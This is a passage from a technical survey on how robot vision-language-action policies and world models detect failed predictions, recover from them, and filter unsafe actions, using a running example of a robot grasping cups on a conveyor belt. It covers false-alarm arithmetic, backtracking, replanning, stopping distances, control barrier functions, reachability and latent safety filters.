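One remedy is to include changed conditions in the calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) used extra runs with added objects, cluttered backgrounds or reworded instructions to train and calibrate a detector that reads a VLA's internal features. On a real Franka arm, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected, rose from 0.75 to 0.81 for one policy and from 0.41 to 0.54 for another. But more than half of the second policy's runs failed, so raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Extra conditions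 help only if they resemble the changes the robot later meets.

### What false alarms cost

A false-alarm rate that sounds low for a single check can be high for a whole run. If each check has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm and a run includes 40 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33.

The robot would interrupt about a third of the runs that were going well. Keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole run at 5 percent would require a rate of no more than 0.13 percent per check.

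Successive checks are correlated because successive images are nearly the same. In CheckVLA's tests on successful runs, about 1.1 percent of individual checks exceeded the threshold. If the checks had been independent, nearly every run of average length (390 steps) would have had a false alarm. Only 4.8 percent of runs did, so the false alarms must have come in clusters. Conformal calibration therefore uses the highest score from each run, which gives a false alarm rate for whole runs without assuming that the checks are independent.

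When failures are rare, even a good checker raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it detects 95 percent of failures, has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per run, and monitors 1,000 runs, 20 of which fail. It raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. If the arm keeps moving while the model computes a new chunk, a false alarm may waste no more than one model call. But the new chunk can be worse than the old one. On ordinary simulated tasks, CheckVLA's interventions turned 2.1 percent of would-be successes into failures. If the arm stops while the model replans, the cup on the belt may be out of reach before the arm moves again.

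## How does a robot correct course after a failed prediction?

After a robot detects a failed prediction, it can do anything from slightly shifting its next movement to stopping and calling a person. The table lists six responses in order of how much they change and shows how each applies to the missed cup. In this example, the belt is running at 40 centimetres per second instead of 20, and the fingers have closed 12 centimetres behind the cup.

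| Response | What the robot does about the cup | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the next action | Shifts the gripper's target further along the belt | The fingers have already closed |
| Discard the rest of the chunk | Cancels the lift and computes new actions from the latest image | The policy may never have learned to recover from a miss |
| Return to an earlier state | Opens the fingers and moves back above the belt | The cup has moved on |
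| Change the plan | Waits for the next cup | The model still has the wrong belt speed |
| Revise the model | Changes the belt speed from 20 to 40 | The speed may change again |
| Stop and ask for help | Halts and calls an operator | Cups keep arriving in the meantime |

To choose among these responses, a robot needs some idea of what went wrong. *ROBOBRIDGE* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for failures about five times a second. When it finds one, the robot stops, and a large language model that can read images diagnoses the problem and chooses whether to repeat the movement, compute a new path, replan, or examine the scene again before replanning. The aim is to pick the least demanding response that will work. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, adding the check and the diagnosis raised the success rate from 6.6 to 14.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language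 model, but made no difference with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Interrupting a chunk

VLA-Corrector, the monitor that Pan and colleagues use to interrupt chunks, contains a network with about 40 million parameters. The network learns from demonstrations how an action changes the latent state over a short interval. While the robot moves, the program compares the predicted change with the change between two camera images:

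E = 1 − cos(predicted change, observed change).

E is 0 when the two changes point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Comparing changes instead of whole latent states removes anything that stays the same, such as the wall behind the belt. But E does not depend on the size of the change, so a cup that moves in the expected direction at twice the expected speed may hardly raise E.

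The alarm threshold adapts to the last 15 scores:

T = M + 3·MAD,

where M is their median and MAD is the median distance of the scores from M. If M is 0.10 and MAD is 0.02, the threshold is 0.16. One high score, perhaps from a passing shadow, doesn't trigger an interruption. The score has to exceed the threshold five times, and the count restarts if the score falls below a second threshold, M + 2·MAD.

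This rule can miss a slow drift. If the score rises by the same amount s at every step, the median is 7s below the latest score and the MAD is 4s. The threshold is then always 5s above the latest score, so the alarm never goes off.

After an interruption, the program discards the remaining actions and computes a new chunk. The new chunk may repeat the error because the same policy computes it. In most demonstrations, closed fingers next to a cup are holding it, so after a missed grasp the policy may start the lift again. When *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) gave three VLAs twice the usual number of steps on LIBERO's long household tasks, the policies kept computing new chunks, but success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

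Pan and colleagues therefore guide the first chunk after an interruption. The program subtracts the observed change from the expected change to find the missing change. If the gripper should have moved 4 centimetres towards a stationary cup but moved only 1, the missing change is 3 centimetres in the same direction. As the policy removes noise from the new chunk, the small network predicts the effect of the chunk's first action, and the program adjusts the chunk so that this effect points in the same direction as the missing change. If someone has moved the cup, however, the missing change may point to where the cup used to be.

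The main comparison used π0.5 on the 50 RoboTwin tasks, with 5,000 attempts per method. The monitor and the extra interruptions take computing time, so Pan and colleagues included a version without the monitor that replanned more often and took just as long per action.

| Method | Success | Model calls per attempt | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 actions per chunk | 65.4% | 5.7 | 8.1 ms |
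| 30 actions per chunk | 69.4% | 9.4 | 10.0 ms |
| VLA-Corrector, up to 50 actions | 73.1% | 6.9 | 10.0 ms |

At equal latency, the monitored robot did 3.7 percentage points better with 27 percent fewer model calls. With this many attempts, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so choosing when to replan helped more than replanning often.

The evidence for the guidance is weaker. On MetaWorld, interruptions alone raised π0.5's success rate from 48.7 to 60.4 percent, and adding guidance raised it to 64.4. But another table in the paper reports 58.7 percent for the full method with the same policy and chunk length, which is lower than the result for interruptions alone. Stronger guidance was no better, with success rates of 60.7 percent at ten times the standard setting and 58.9 percent at a hundred times.

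On a real PiPER arm, success over nine tasks rose from 55.6 to 73.3 percent. The gain was 8 percentage points on ordinary pick-and-place tasks and 28 points when a person moved the object or the target during the attempt. The reaction is still delayed because, at 50 actions a second, five high scores take at least 0.1 seconds and the guided chunk takes another 0.24, during which the cup on the faster belt moves about 14 centimetres.

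A system can also keep the old prediction and update it. In an example from *Revision, Not Restart* (2026), a world action model predicted that the robot would make contact at step 60, but the camera showed that the arm was still approaching. The program moved the predicted contact to a later step. On two sets of benchmark tasks, updating visual plans this way gave success rates 8.2 and 4.9 percentage points higher than generating new ones.

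### Going back and trying again

A policy may recover more easily from a situation that resembles its training data. *Back to the Manifold* (2022) describes a controller that estimates how common each state is in the demonstrations and moves the robot towards more common ones.

Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, reverses the arm's recent path. A small network uses the VLA's internal features to estimate the probability that the attempt will fail. If the probability is too high, the arm retraces its movements, reopening the gripper if it passes the point where the gripper closed, and the unchanged policy tries again. The program records the arm's actual movements rather than the commands, because an arm that had pushed against an obstacle would otherwise reverse a movement that never happened.

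On LIBERO's long tasks, Backtrack raised the success rate from 61.0 to 68.4 percent for SmolVLA, from 85.3 to 92.4 percent for π0-FAST, and from 94.7 to 96.3 percent for π0.5. Landeg and Tambe tested it only in simulation.

Whether going back is worthwhile depends on how often the policy fails. If S is the share of attempts that would have succeeded and F the share that would have failed, the success rate changes by

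cF − bS,

where c is the fraction of failures that the method repairs and b the fraction of successes that it ruins. On LIBERO's object-handling tasks, π0.5 already succeeds in 99.2 percent of attempts. Ruining 1 percent of those successes would cost more than repairing every failure would gain. On the long tasks, a lower alarm threshold combined with longer retreats reduced π0.5's success from 94.7 to 92.8 percent.

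Retracing the path returns the arm to its old position but doesn't move the cup back. The robot can try again if the belt has stopped, but if the belt is still running, the cup travels another 40 centimetres during a one-second retreat. Retreating can still give an overhead camera a clear view of the belt. *Learning and Verifying Progress* (2026) uses a similar idea for navigation. After a wrong turn, the agent returns to its last verified point, looks in all directions and chooses the most useful view before retrying.

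Two other methods choose return points based on task progress. See, Plan, Rewind goes back to an earlier milestone when progress stalls. When a subtask is about 90 percent complete, *CycleVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to assess whether the subtask is likely to fail and to choose where to go back to. For the retry, the policy generates eight action candidates, and the program selects the one closest on average to the others. This avoids unusual actions but may repeat the policy's most common choice even if that choice caused the failure. In a test by Yoon and colleagues, CycleVLA succeeded in 7.5 percent of attempts on five kitchen tasks, compared with 27.1 percent for a policy in their own competing framework.

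In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) let the robot continue from where it is but give it a familiar goal. Before the robot first moves, their model generates a series of images showing how the task should unfold. After a failure, a selector chooses one of up to five of these images, from one step back to four steps ahead. The policy then computes actions that lead from the real current image towards the chosen one. The selector learned from simulations in which the robot tried each image as a goal after the same failure.

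Shin and colleagues tested the methods on LIBERO, disturbing each attempt once by shifting the gripper or the object, or by laying the object on its side.

| Method | Success after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Policy that See, Plan, Rewind builds on | 48.3% |
| See, Plan, Rewind | 50.6% |
| Policy that Shin and colleagues build on | 56.3% |
| Same policy, returning to real past images | 62.3% |
| Familiar future, with its own failure detector | 64.4% |
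| Familiar future, told when the disturbance occurred | 74.0% |

The method improved on the original policy by 17.7 percentage points when the program was given the time of the disturbance, and by 8.1 points when it had to detect the failure itself. Late or mistaken detection therefore removed more than half of this gain. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 61.1 percent of 90 trials. It suits stationary scenes best, because if a conveyor belt speeds up after an image is generated, the image may show a cup in a place it has already passed.

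### How many failures does a complete system repair?

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) counted each stage of recovery separately. The monitor, developed at Siemens, estimates which step the robot is on, whether something has failed and whether the task is complete, using only camera images and the task instruction. A program then triggers one of several prepared recovery procedures. In the real-robot task, one arm picked up a reel and handed it to a second arm, which placed it in a box. The simulated task was sorting tools.

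| Count | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Failures repaired | 13 | 11 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |

If the three undetected failures and two failed repairs on the real robot each occurred in a different trial, they would account for all five unfinished trials. Better recovery procedures could then have saved only the two trials with failed repairs. After an undetected failure, the program may continue as if the step had worked, for example by starting the handover with an empty gripper.

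The robot never started an unnecessary recovery in 40 trials, but with so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. The detection rate of 15 out of 18 also comes from a small sample, so the true rate could be from about 60 to 95 percent. Each check takes 180 to 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a reel in a gripper, but the cup on the faster belt moves 8 centimetres in that time.

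### Correcting a plan written by a language model

Many robots use a language model to divide an instruction into steps, which other components carry out. Such a plan can fail even when every movement works, because it may rest on a false assumption about the scene. Inner Monologue, a system from 2022, gives the language model reports on the scene and on whether each action succeeded, so that the model can use them to choose the next step. In the case of the missed cup, the model would receive a report that the grasp had failed and could call for another attempt.

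A written record can also help a VLA correct course. In one example from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model recorded that the robot had not secured the object, then instructed it to reopen the gripper and try again. Without this memory, the robot could remain stuck until its time ran out.

*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) focuses on discoveries rather than failed actions. For example, a robot may open a box successfully and find an object inside that the plan doesn't mention. The paper's program has a language model correct the plan only if the object needs handling that the plan lacks, or if it blocks a later step. A phone lying where a mug should go has to be moved, but elsewhere it can stay. While the language model writes the extra steps, the robot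 continues with steps that the correction can't affect. The program then puts urgent new steps at the front of the plan and the others later.

On 14 simulated kitchen and grill tasks, with ten trials each, this system succeeded in 92.1 percent of trials. Inner Monologue, using the same language model and robot controls, succeeded in 45.0 percent and needed about four times as many model calls. The tasks were designed around hidden objects, which favours a system built to handle them.

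When the language model rewrote all the remaining steps after each discovery, instead of keeping the valid part of the plan, success fell from 95.0 to 75.0 percent on the kitchen tasks and from 86.7 to 56.7 percent on the grill tasks. A check of the proposed plan caught 179 of the 257 recorded errors before they reached the robot. Of the 96 trials with at least one recorded error, 85 still succeeded. But the robot waited an average of 141 seconds for each correction, which is too slow to help it catch the current cup, though a planner like this could still decide what to do about a run of missed cups.

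### Correcting the model itself

If the belt now runs permanently at 40 centimetres per second, a robot that only retries will miss the next cup for the same reason. The Feedback World Model can offset this steady error without changing the model. *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead has an AI coding agent rewrite the model.

EMPIRIC starts with a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid objects move and collide. When a prediction fails, the agent replays the recorded actions in the simulator and compares the results with the recorded observations. It first tries to explain any differences by changing values such as friction or mass. If no values fit, it adds code for a missing mechanism. For example, two glued blocks may separate in one lift and stay together in another, although they look the same both times. The agent can add a hidden timer that bonds the blocks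 after they have been in contact long enough.

Several explanations often fit the same data, so the agent keeps a range of plausible values. It simulates each candidate plan with many values from that range and chooses the plan that succeeds most often. If the result depends on an uncertain value, the agent can run an experiment first. Measuring a few more cups, for example, would show whether the belt's speed had changed or one photograph had been misleading.

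Liang and colleagues ran EMPIRIC five times in each of five simulated settings. It solved every task in all 25 runs, while three alternative agents did so in 14 to 16. On a real robot, it learned the force of a fan and the masses of two dominoes from two gusts of air. It then planned to knock one domino into the other and predicted that the second would slide 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3. The domino slid 9.9 centimetres. This was a single demonstration, and the agent was given the objects' shapes in advance. The median simulated run took 107 minutes, so this kind of correction helps with later tasks rather than with the movement under way.

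### Errors that no correction can undo

A robot can correct some failures, such as a fallen cup, but not others, such as spilled coffee or an injury to someone's hand. Shin and colleagues excluded irreversible failures from their tests, so their success rates apply only to errors the robot had a chance to repair. Yoon and colleagues found that some mistakes during contact left objects in positions where further attempts were futile. Returning the arm to an earlier position can also push objects out of place.

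One of EMPIRIC's simulated tasks shows how much accounting for uncertainty matters in such cases. The agent had to release balloons tied to a box so that the box floated at a certain height, and any balloon that touched the ceiling burst. The full system succeeded in all five runs. It succeeded in only two without its method for estimating unknown values and in three without explicit uncertainty, and a balloon burst in each of the five failed runs. In one of them, the agent relied on a simulation that predicted 15 millimetres of clearance below the ceiling, although the box had previously risen further than predicted. The full system used such past errors to reject a release with little clearance.

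Stopping isn't always safe either, because an arm that freezes while tipping a jug keeps pouring. Methods for deciding when to call a person are less developed than those for the other responses. Ajith and colleagues leave this to future work, and Yoon and colleagues say robots still need reliable rules for when to stop retrying.

### When late corrections cause oscillation

A correction can create a new error if it responds to an old measurement. Suppose the gripper is 4 centimetres to the right of a stationary cup, and the program moves it by a fraction K of the measured error at every step. If each measurement is two steps old, the error follows

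x(t+1) = x(t) − K·x(t−2).

| Step | No delay, K = 1 | Two-step delay, K = 1 | Two-step delay, K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 cm | 4 cm | 4 cm |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | −4 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | 12 | −0.56 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 | −0.5 |

In the middle column, the first correction puts the gripper exactly over the cup. But the next two measurements still show the old error of 4 centimetres, so the program moves the gripper another 8 centimetres to the left. When it receives measurements of the overshoot, it corrects too far in the other direction, and the swings keep growing. With this delay, the swings die out only if K is below about 0.62.

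With a small K, the gripper lags behind a moving cup. If the belt carries the cup 0.4 centimetres during each 20-millisecond step, a gripper that corrects a quarter of the measured error at each step settles 1.6 centimetres behind the cup, which is more than its clearance. To avoid this lag, it must also predict the belt's movement. The Smith predictor allows a larger K by accounting for commands whose effects don't yet appear in the delayed measurement.

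A program can also wait until the effect of one correction is visible before making another. VLA-Corrector blocks new interruptions for ten steps, and Backtrack usually waits 50 steps after a retreat. At 50 actions a second, ten steps last 0.2 seconds, so if the first correction was wrong, the cup on the faster belt moves another 8 centimetres before VLA-Corrector can interrupt again.

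## Can an action be checked before it is taken?

To avoid irreversible damage, a robot has to reject a harmful movement before making it, when there is no camera image of the result. It can check the movement against another prediction, or against rules about distance, speed and braking that apply regardless of what the generative model predicts.

### Choosing the most believable future

Some of the futures that a WAM generates from the same image are more accurate than others. In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) use this variation in LingBot-VA without changing the model. Before each chunk, their program generates several futures, each with its own actions, and carries out the actions from the future it estimates will match reality best.

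At first the program ranks the futures by two signals from the generation process. The surprisal of a video, −log p(video | history), is high when the model itself considers the video improbable. The path effort measures how much the actions keep changing while the model removes noise from them. The program rescales both signals and picks the future with the lowest score

c = λ · surprisal + (1 − λ) · path effort.

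After the robot moves, the program compares the chosen future with the real images. If the mismatch is twice its running average, the program sets λ to half its normal value for the next choice. It also trains a small network to predict the mismatch from features available during generation. Once the network has enough examples, its prediction replaces the surprisal.

Predicting the mismatch is useful because it is associated with failure. When Zhang and colleagues sorted runs by their mismatch over the first three chunks, 4.9 percent of the lowest quarter failed, compared with 21.2 percent of the highest.

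With the fully trained LingBot-VA, selection raised the success rate on randomised RoboTwin scenes only from 91.6 to 92.3 percent. The gain was larger with a version trained on few randomised scenes. The table compares ways of selecting a future with that version.

| How the program chooses | Success |
|---|---|
| Generates a single future | 55.8% |
| At random among several | 53.5% |
| Lowest path effort | 55.1% |
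| Lowest surprisal | 55.4% |
| Lowest predicted mismatch | 59.3% |
| Full method | 60.9% |

Choosing a future with either of the model's own signals worked no better than taking the first one generated. Nearly all of the gain required the network trained on real images. Success on three-stage tasks rose from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, but the averages imply that only five or six of the 50 tasks have three stages. On a real Franka arm, the method completed a hammering task under coloured light when the unaided model failed, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates for this test.

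The method always carries out one of the futures, even if all of them are bad, because it scores them only relative to each other. It also rewards accuracy rather than success, so a future that correctly showed the gripper missing the cup would score well.

### Estimating the risk of a proposed chunk

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, built a monitor that can flag a proposed chunk of actions as risky. One network, the detector, estimates from the current camera image how likely the attempt is to fail. A second network takes the same image and the proposed actions, and predicts the latent state that the detector would compute from the image after those actions. The detector's last layer converts this predicted state into a future risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current or the future risk exceeds its threshold, which Liu and colleagues set by conformal calibration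 on successful runs.

As in Foresight, the networks learn from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. The target risk stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. An image from halfway through a failed run therefore gets a target of 0.5, even if the robot made its mistake much later.

Half of the main score in the tests depends on avoiding false alarms in successful runs, and half on detecting failures, with earlier alarms scoring higher. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.5, as would one that raised an alarm at the start of every run.

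| Policy and tasks | Best other method | Current risk only | Future risk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (a VLA), LIBERO | 0.622 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 |
| π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), LIBERO | 0.758 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 |
| π0.5, eight RoboTwin tasks | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Fast-WAM, eight RoboTwin tasks | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 |

Most of the monitor's ability comes from recognising trouble that is already visible. Looking ahead added between 0.01 and 0.03 to the score from the current image alone. The second network does use the actions, since its score with OpenVLA fell from 0.683 to 0.618 when it received actions from a different run of the same task.

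On a real robot controlled by π0.5, the monitor scored 0.82 for stacking plates, 0.72 for picking up cubes and 0.60 for folding cloth. A detector that uses the policy's internal features did slightly better on folding cloth. Checking a chunk added 14 milliseconds, about as long as an FFDC check takes. In these trials, the program only recorded the alarms and the robot kept going. The results therefore measure how well the alarms matched the failures, but not how many failures the robot would have avoided by acting on them or how many good runs it would have interrupted.

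### When a model approves its own mistake

If a model wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, a check that relies on the model will approve it. In the earlier example of optimism bias, a model showed the cup rising in 83 percent of its videos even though the gripper closed in the wrong place. Suppose half of all proposed grasps would fail, and the robot carries out a grasp only if a single generated video shows success. If the model always predicts success for good grasps, 45 percent of the approved grasps still fail. A check that passed every good grasp but only 20 percent of the bad ones would reduce this to 17 percent.

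Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, measured this kind of approval on a real arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice 50 times while a world model estimated the probability that the next actions would cause a spill. A model that used only camera images, which couldn't show whether the bottle was full, put this probability below 20 percent for more than half of the action chunks that did cause a spill. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake once.

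In *τ0-WM*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues describe a model that proposes several action chunks. If the best one looks unreliable, a simulator generates the future that each chunk would produce and scores its progress. The model then uses the most promising future to revise its plan. The simulator and the part that proposes actions share the same underlying video network and the same mixture of training data. The data includes failed runs, which should make the simulator less optimistic, but the two parts can still share a blind spot.

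One remedy is to give the check its own network, as in CheckVLA. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal and a block stood in a different place each time. If a check refused a push, the ball braked instead. Mootz and colleagues compared checks that read the planner's latent state with one that had a separate image encoder, trained only to tell safe pushes from dangerous ones. They set each check's threshold to accept about 2 percent of dangerous pushes.

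| Source of the check's information | Accepted pushes that would hit the block | Refused safe pushes | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 0% | 72% |
| Planner's latent state | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Same, with safety labels added to its training | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's encoder received images of the block but left it out of the latent state. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the check on the planner's latent state never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one. The check that used a separate encoder did so in 86 percent of pairs. That check also cut the share of runs that ended against a wall from 37 to 6 percent, and against the block from 11 to 1 percent. These results come from one simple environment. A separate encoder can't recover what the camera doesn't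 record, such as the rice in the bottle.

Another approach is to train an ensemble, several copies of a network that start from different random values. The copies tend to disagree where the training data are thin, so the robot can treat disagreement as a warning. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of five on Dreamer-type latent-state models in four simulated tasks. Disagreement was a useful sign of error in single-step predictions. Longer predictions tended to drift towards states that were common in the training data, where the copies agreed again even though the true error kept growing. On the belt, such a model might start from an unfamiliar cup lying on its side and end up predicting an ordinary cup in the grasp, with all five copies in agreement.

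Calibration on real outcomes does not require a model that can detect its own errors. Kim and colleagues used their 50 real spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12 percent of the movements that cause a spill. To meet that target, the robot could pour only if the predicted probability of a spill was below 24 percent with touch data, or below 2 percent with the camera alone. They then ran 50 new trials for each bottle and each model.

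| Bottle | Robot poured, camera only | Robot poured, camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both checks came close to the intended error rate, but the camera-only check treated full and empty bottles almost alike and stayed safe by refusing nearly every action. Calibration can limit how often a check is wrong but can't add information missing from the check's input.

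The limit also applies only to the average over all hazards. In the maze, the check on the planner's latent state accepted about 2 percent of dangerous pushes overall, as intended, but 15 percent of those that would hit the block. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the check on random pushes, and a planner that selects promising pushes may encounter a different mix of hazards.

### How fast may the arm move?

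Some checks need no prediction of what the scene will look like. If an arm moves towards a box, the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the braking distance, must fit into the free space:

v·D + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

Here v is the speed, D the delay between a change in the scene and the start of braking, b the deceleration, and d the free distance. Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

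v = −bD + √(b²D² + 2bd).

The table uses 0.5 metres of free space and braking at 2 metres per second squared.

| Delay | Highest speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.54 m/s | 43 cm | 7 cm |
| 0.3 s | 0.94 m/s | 28 cm | 22 cm |
| 0.1 s | 1.23 m/s | 12 cm | 38 cm |

At a delay of 0.8 seconds, the arm uses most of its free space before it begins to brake, so stronger brakes hardly help. Doubling the deceleration raises the permitted speed only to 0.57 metres per second. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the same doubling raises it to 1.64 metres per second.

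The rule becomes much stricter if the obstacle approaches. If a person's hand moves towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second until the arm has stopped, the arm's highest allowed speed is 0.81 metres per second with the short delay and 0.09 with the long one.

Cai and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.8 seconds for their robot, but a stopping rule must be based on the longest possible delay of whatever triggers the brakes. If a distance sensor and a short program can stop the arm within 0.1 seconds, the arm may move at 1.23 metres per second even though the generative model takes 0.8 seconds to respond.

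### Safe sets, barriers and reachability

A safe set is a set of states that the robot can always avoid leaving. For the arm and the box, ignoring the delay, a state is safe if

h = d − v²/(2b)

is at least zero, so that the arm can still stop in time. A safety filter passes a proposed action if it keeps the robot inside the safe set, and otherwise changes or blocks it.

A control barrier function is a function such as h, together with a limit on how quickly it may fall. In steps of time, the limit is

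h(t+1) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(t),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer the robot comes to the edge of the safe set, the less of its remaining margin it may use in one step. Suppose the arm is 0.5 metres from the box and moves at 1 metre per second, which makes h 0.25 metres. With γ = 0.1 and steps of 20 milliseconds, the filter lets the arm keep its speed for three steps. A fourth would reduce h from 0.19 to 0.17 metres, just below the limit of 0.171. The filter therefore picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which slows the arm slightly while it is still 44 centimetres away.

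Someone has to find a suitable h, which is easy for one arm and one box but hard for a crowded kitchen. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe set instead. The engineer supplies a model f of how the robot moves and a function ℓ that is negative in every failed state, for example the distance to the box. Each state s then gets the value

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

V is the smallest margin the robot will have before failure, now or later, if it always takes the best action from here on. If V is negative, failure is certain whatever the robot does. For example, an arm moving at 1 metre per second, 20 centimetres from the box, needs 25 centimetres to stop. It hasn't touched the box yet, but V is −5 centimetres.

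The standard computation covers the states with a grid. With 100 grid points per quantity, a state made up of distance and speed needs 10,000 points. The angles and speeds of an arm's seven joints would need 10²⁸, and any objects on the table would add more.

### A simple controller that can take over

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, a way to use software that nobody can verify. A complex controller runs the machine as long as a much simpler, thoroughly analysed controller could still bring it to safety. When the machine is about to leave the range of states where that is possible, a small decision program switches to the simple controller. For a robot arm, the complex controller could be a WAM and the simple one a brake.

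Mootz and colleagues use the same logic in their maze. They call a state recoverable if the backup controller, starting there, avoids failure and ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in free space. The filter accepts an action only if the next state is recoverable. From a recoverable state, one step of the backup controller leads to another recoverable state, because the rest of its path stays the same. The complex controller can therefore propose any action without leading the robot to failure.

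Suppose the arm is 30 centimetres from the box and the WAM keeps proposing a speed of 1 metre per second. At that speed, the arm needs 25 centimetres to stop. The decision program accepts two actions of 20 milliseconds each, which bring the arm to 26 centimetres from the box. A third would leave only 24, so the program rejects it and the arm brakes, stopping one centimetre from the box. This works only if the program checks every action just before the motors receive it. If it approved a one-second chunk as a whole, the arm could travel a metre before the next check.

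Each method makes a promise that depends on conditions in the real world.

| Method | Promise | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | The arm stops before the obstacle | A sensor detects the obstacle. The delay never exceeds D. The brakes achieve b with any load the arm carries. |
| Barrier function | The robot never leaves the safe set | It starts inside the set. The model and the measured state are accurate. The motors can always carry out some permitted action. |
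| Reachability | The robot avoids every avoidable failure | The model is accurate, ℓ covers every failure that matters, and the computation of V is exact. |
| Simplex | The robot stays recoverable | The simple controller works from every state classed as recoverable. The switch works in time, even if the complex controller crashes. |

None of these conditions refers to the generative model, but they depend heavily on the sensors and on how people define failure. The simple backup controller also has to suit the task. For an arm tipping a jug, it would have to turn the jug upright.

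### Safety filters that learn from images

It is hard to write an equation for sweets spilling out of a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the hand-written parts of reachability analysis with learned ones. A world model replaces f, and a classifier trained on images labelled safe or failed replaces ℓ. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates V and finds the safest action in each latent state. At every step, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If V is too low there, the robot takes the safest action instead.

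In a simulated task, V turned negative at step 14 of a run, when two blocks began to tip, and they had fallen over by step 28. On a real Franka arm, Nakamura and colleagues tested a policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and 3 of those 4 spilled only one sweet. The filter did not increase spills for a policy that lifted the bag correctly, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it.

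The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which were stiffer. The world model had never learned how such a bag moves. Nakamura and colleagues say the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can all be wrong.

The filter is therefore vulnerable to the self-approval problem again. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering a forbidden area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into it, the next frame showed the car safe somewhere else. V learns from such predictions that the area is harmless.

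UNISafe, the filter from Seo and colleagues, treats high uncertainty as a type of failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and if its predictions differ by more than a threshold, the filter counts that state as failed. V then steers the robot away from states the model can't predict reliably. They tested the filter on 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

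| Filter | Success | Failure | Not completed | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The conformal threshold limits only how often UNISafe flags familiar situations, so the filter can still miss unfamiliar ones.

Cao and Bansal (2026) show such a miss in *When World Models Lie*. They added a slippery patch to a simulated track, and a car crossed the patch at 1.5 times the speed the world model had learned. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low until the car crashed, because all the copies had learned the same speed, which was wrong for the patch, much as every copy of the belt model would predict 20 centimetres per second.

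Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the error directly. At each step, it compares the predicted latent state with the one computed from the new image. From recent residuals it sets a radius q, up to a fixed maximum, and then judges the proposed action by the worst state within that radius of the prediction:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

When predictions have been accurate, q is small and the filter rarely interferes. On the slippery patch, the residuals jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

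Cao and Bansal also tested the filters in 480 runs on a real Franka arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received images that were ten steps (about 0.7 seconds) old, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. UNISafe did about as well as their filter when the arm jerked suddenly, a motion that UNISafe's ensemble detected as unfamiliar. The runs replayed recorded movements, so they don't show whether the robot could have finished the task after an intervention.

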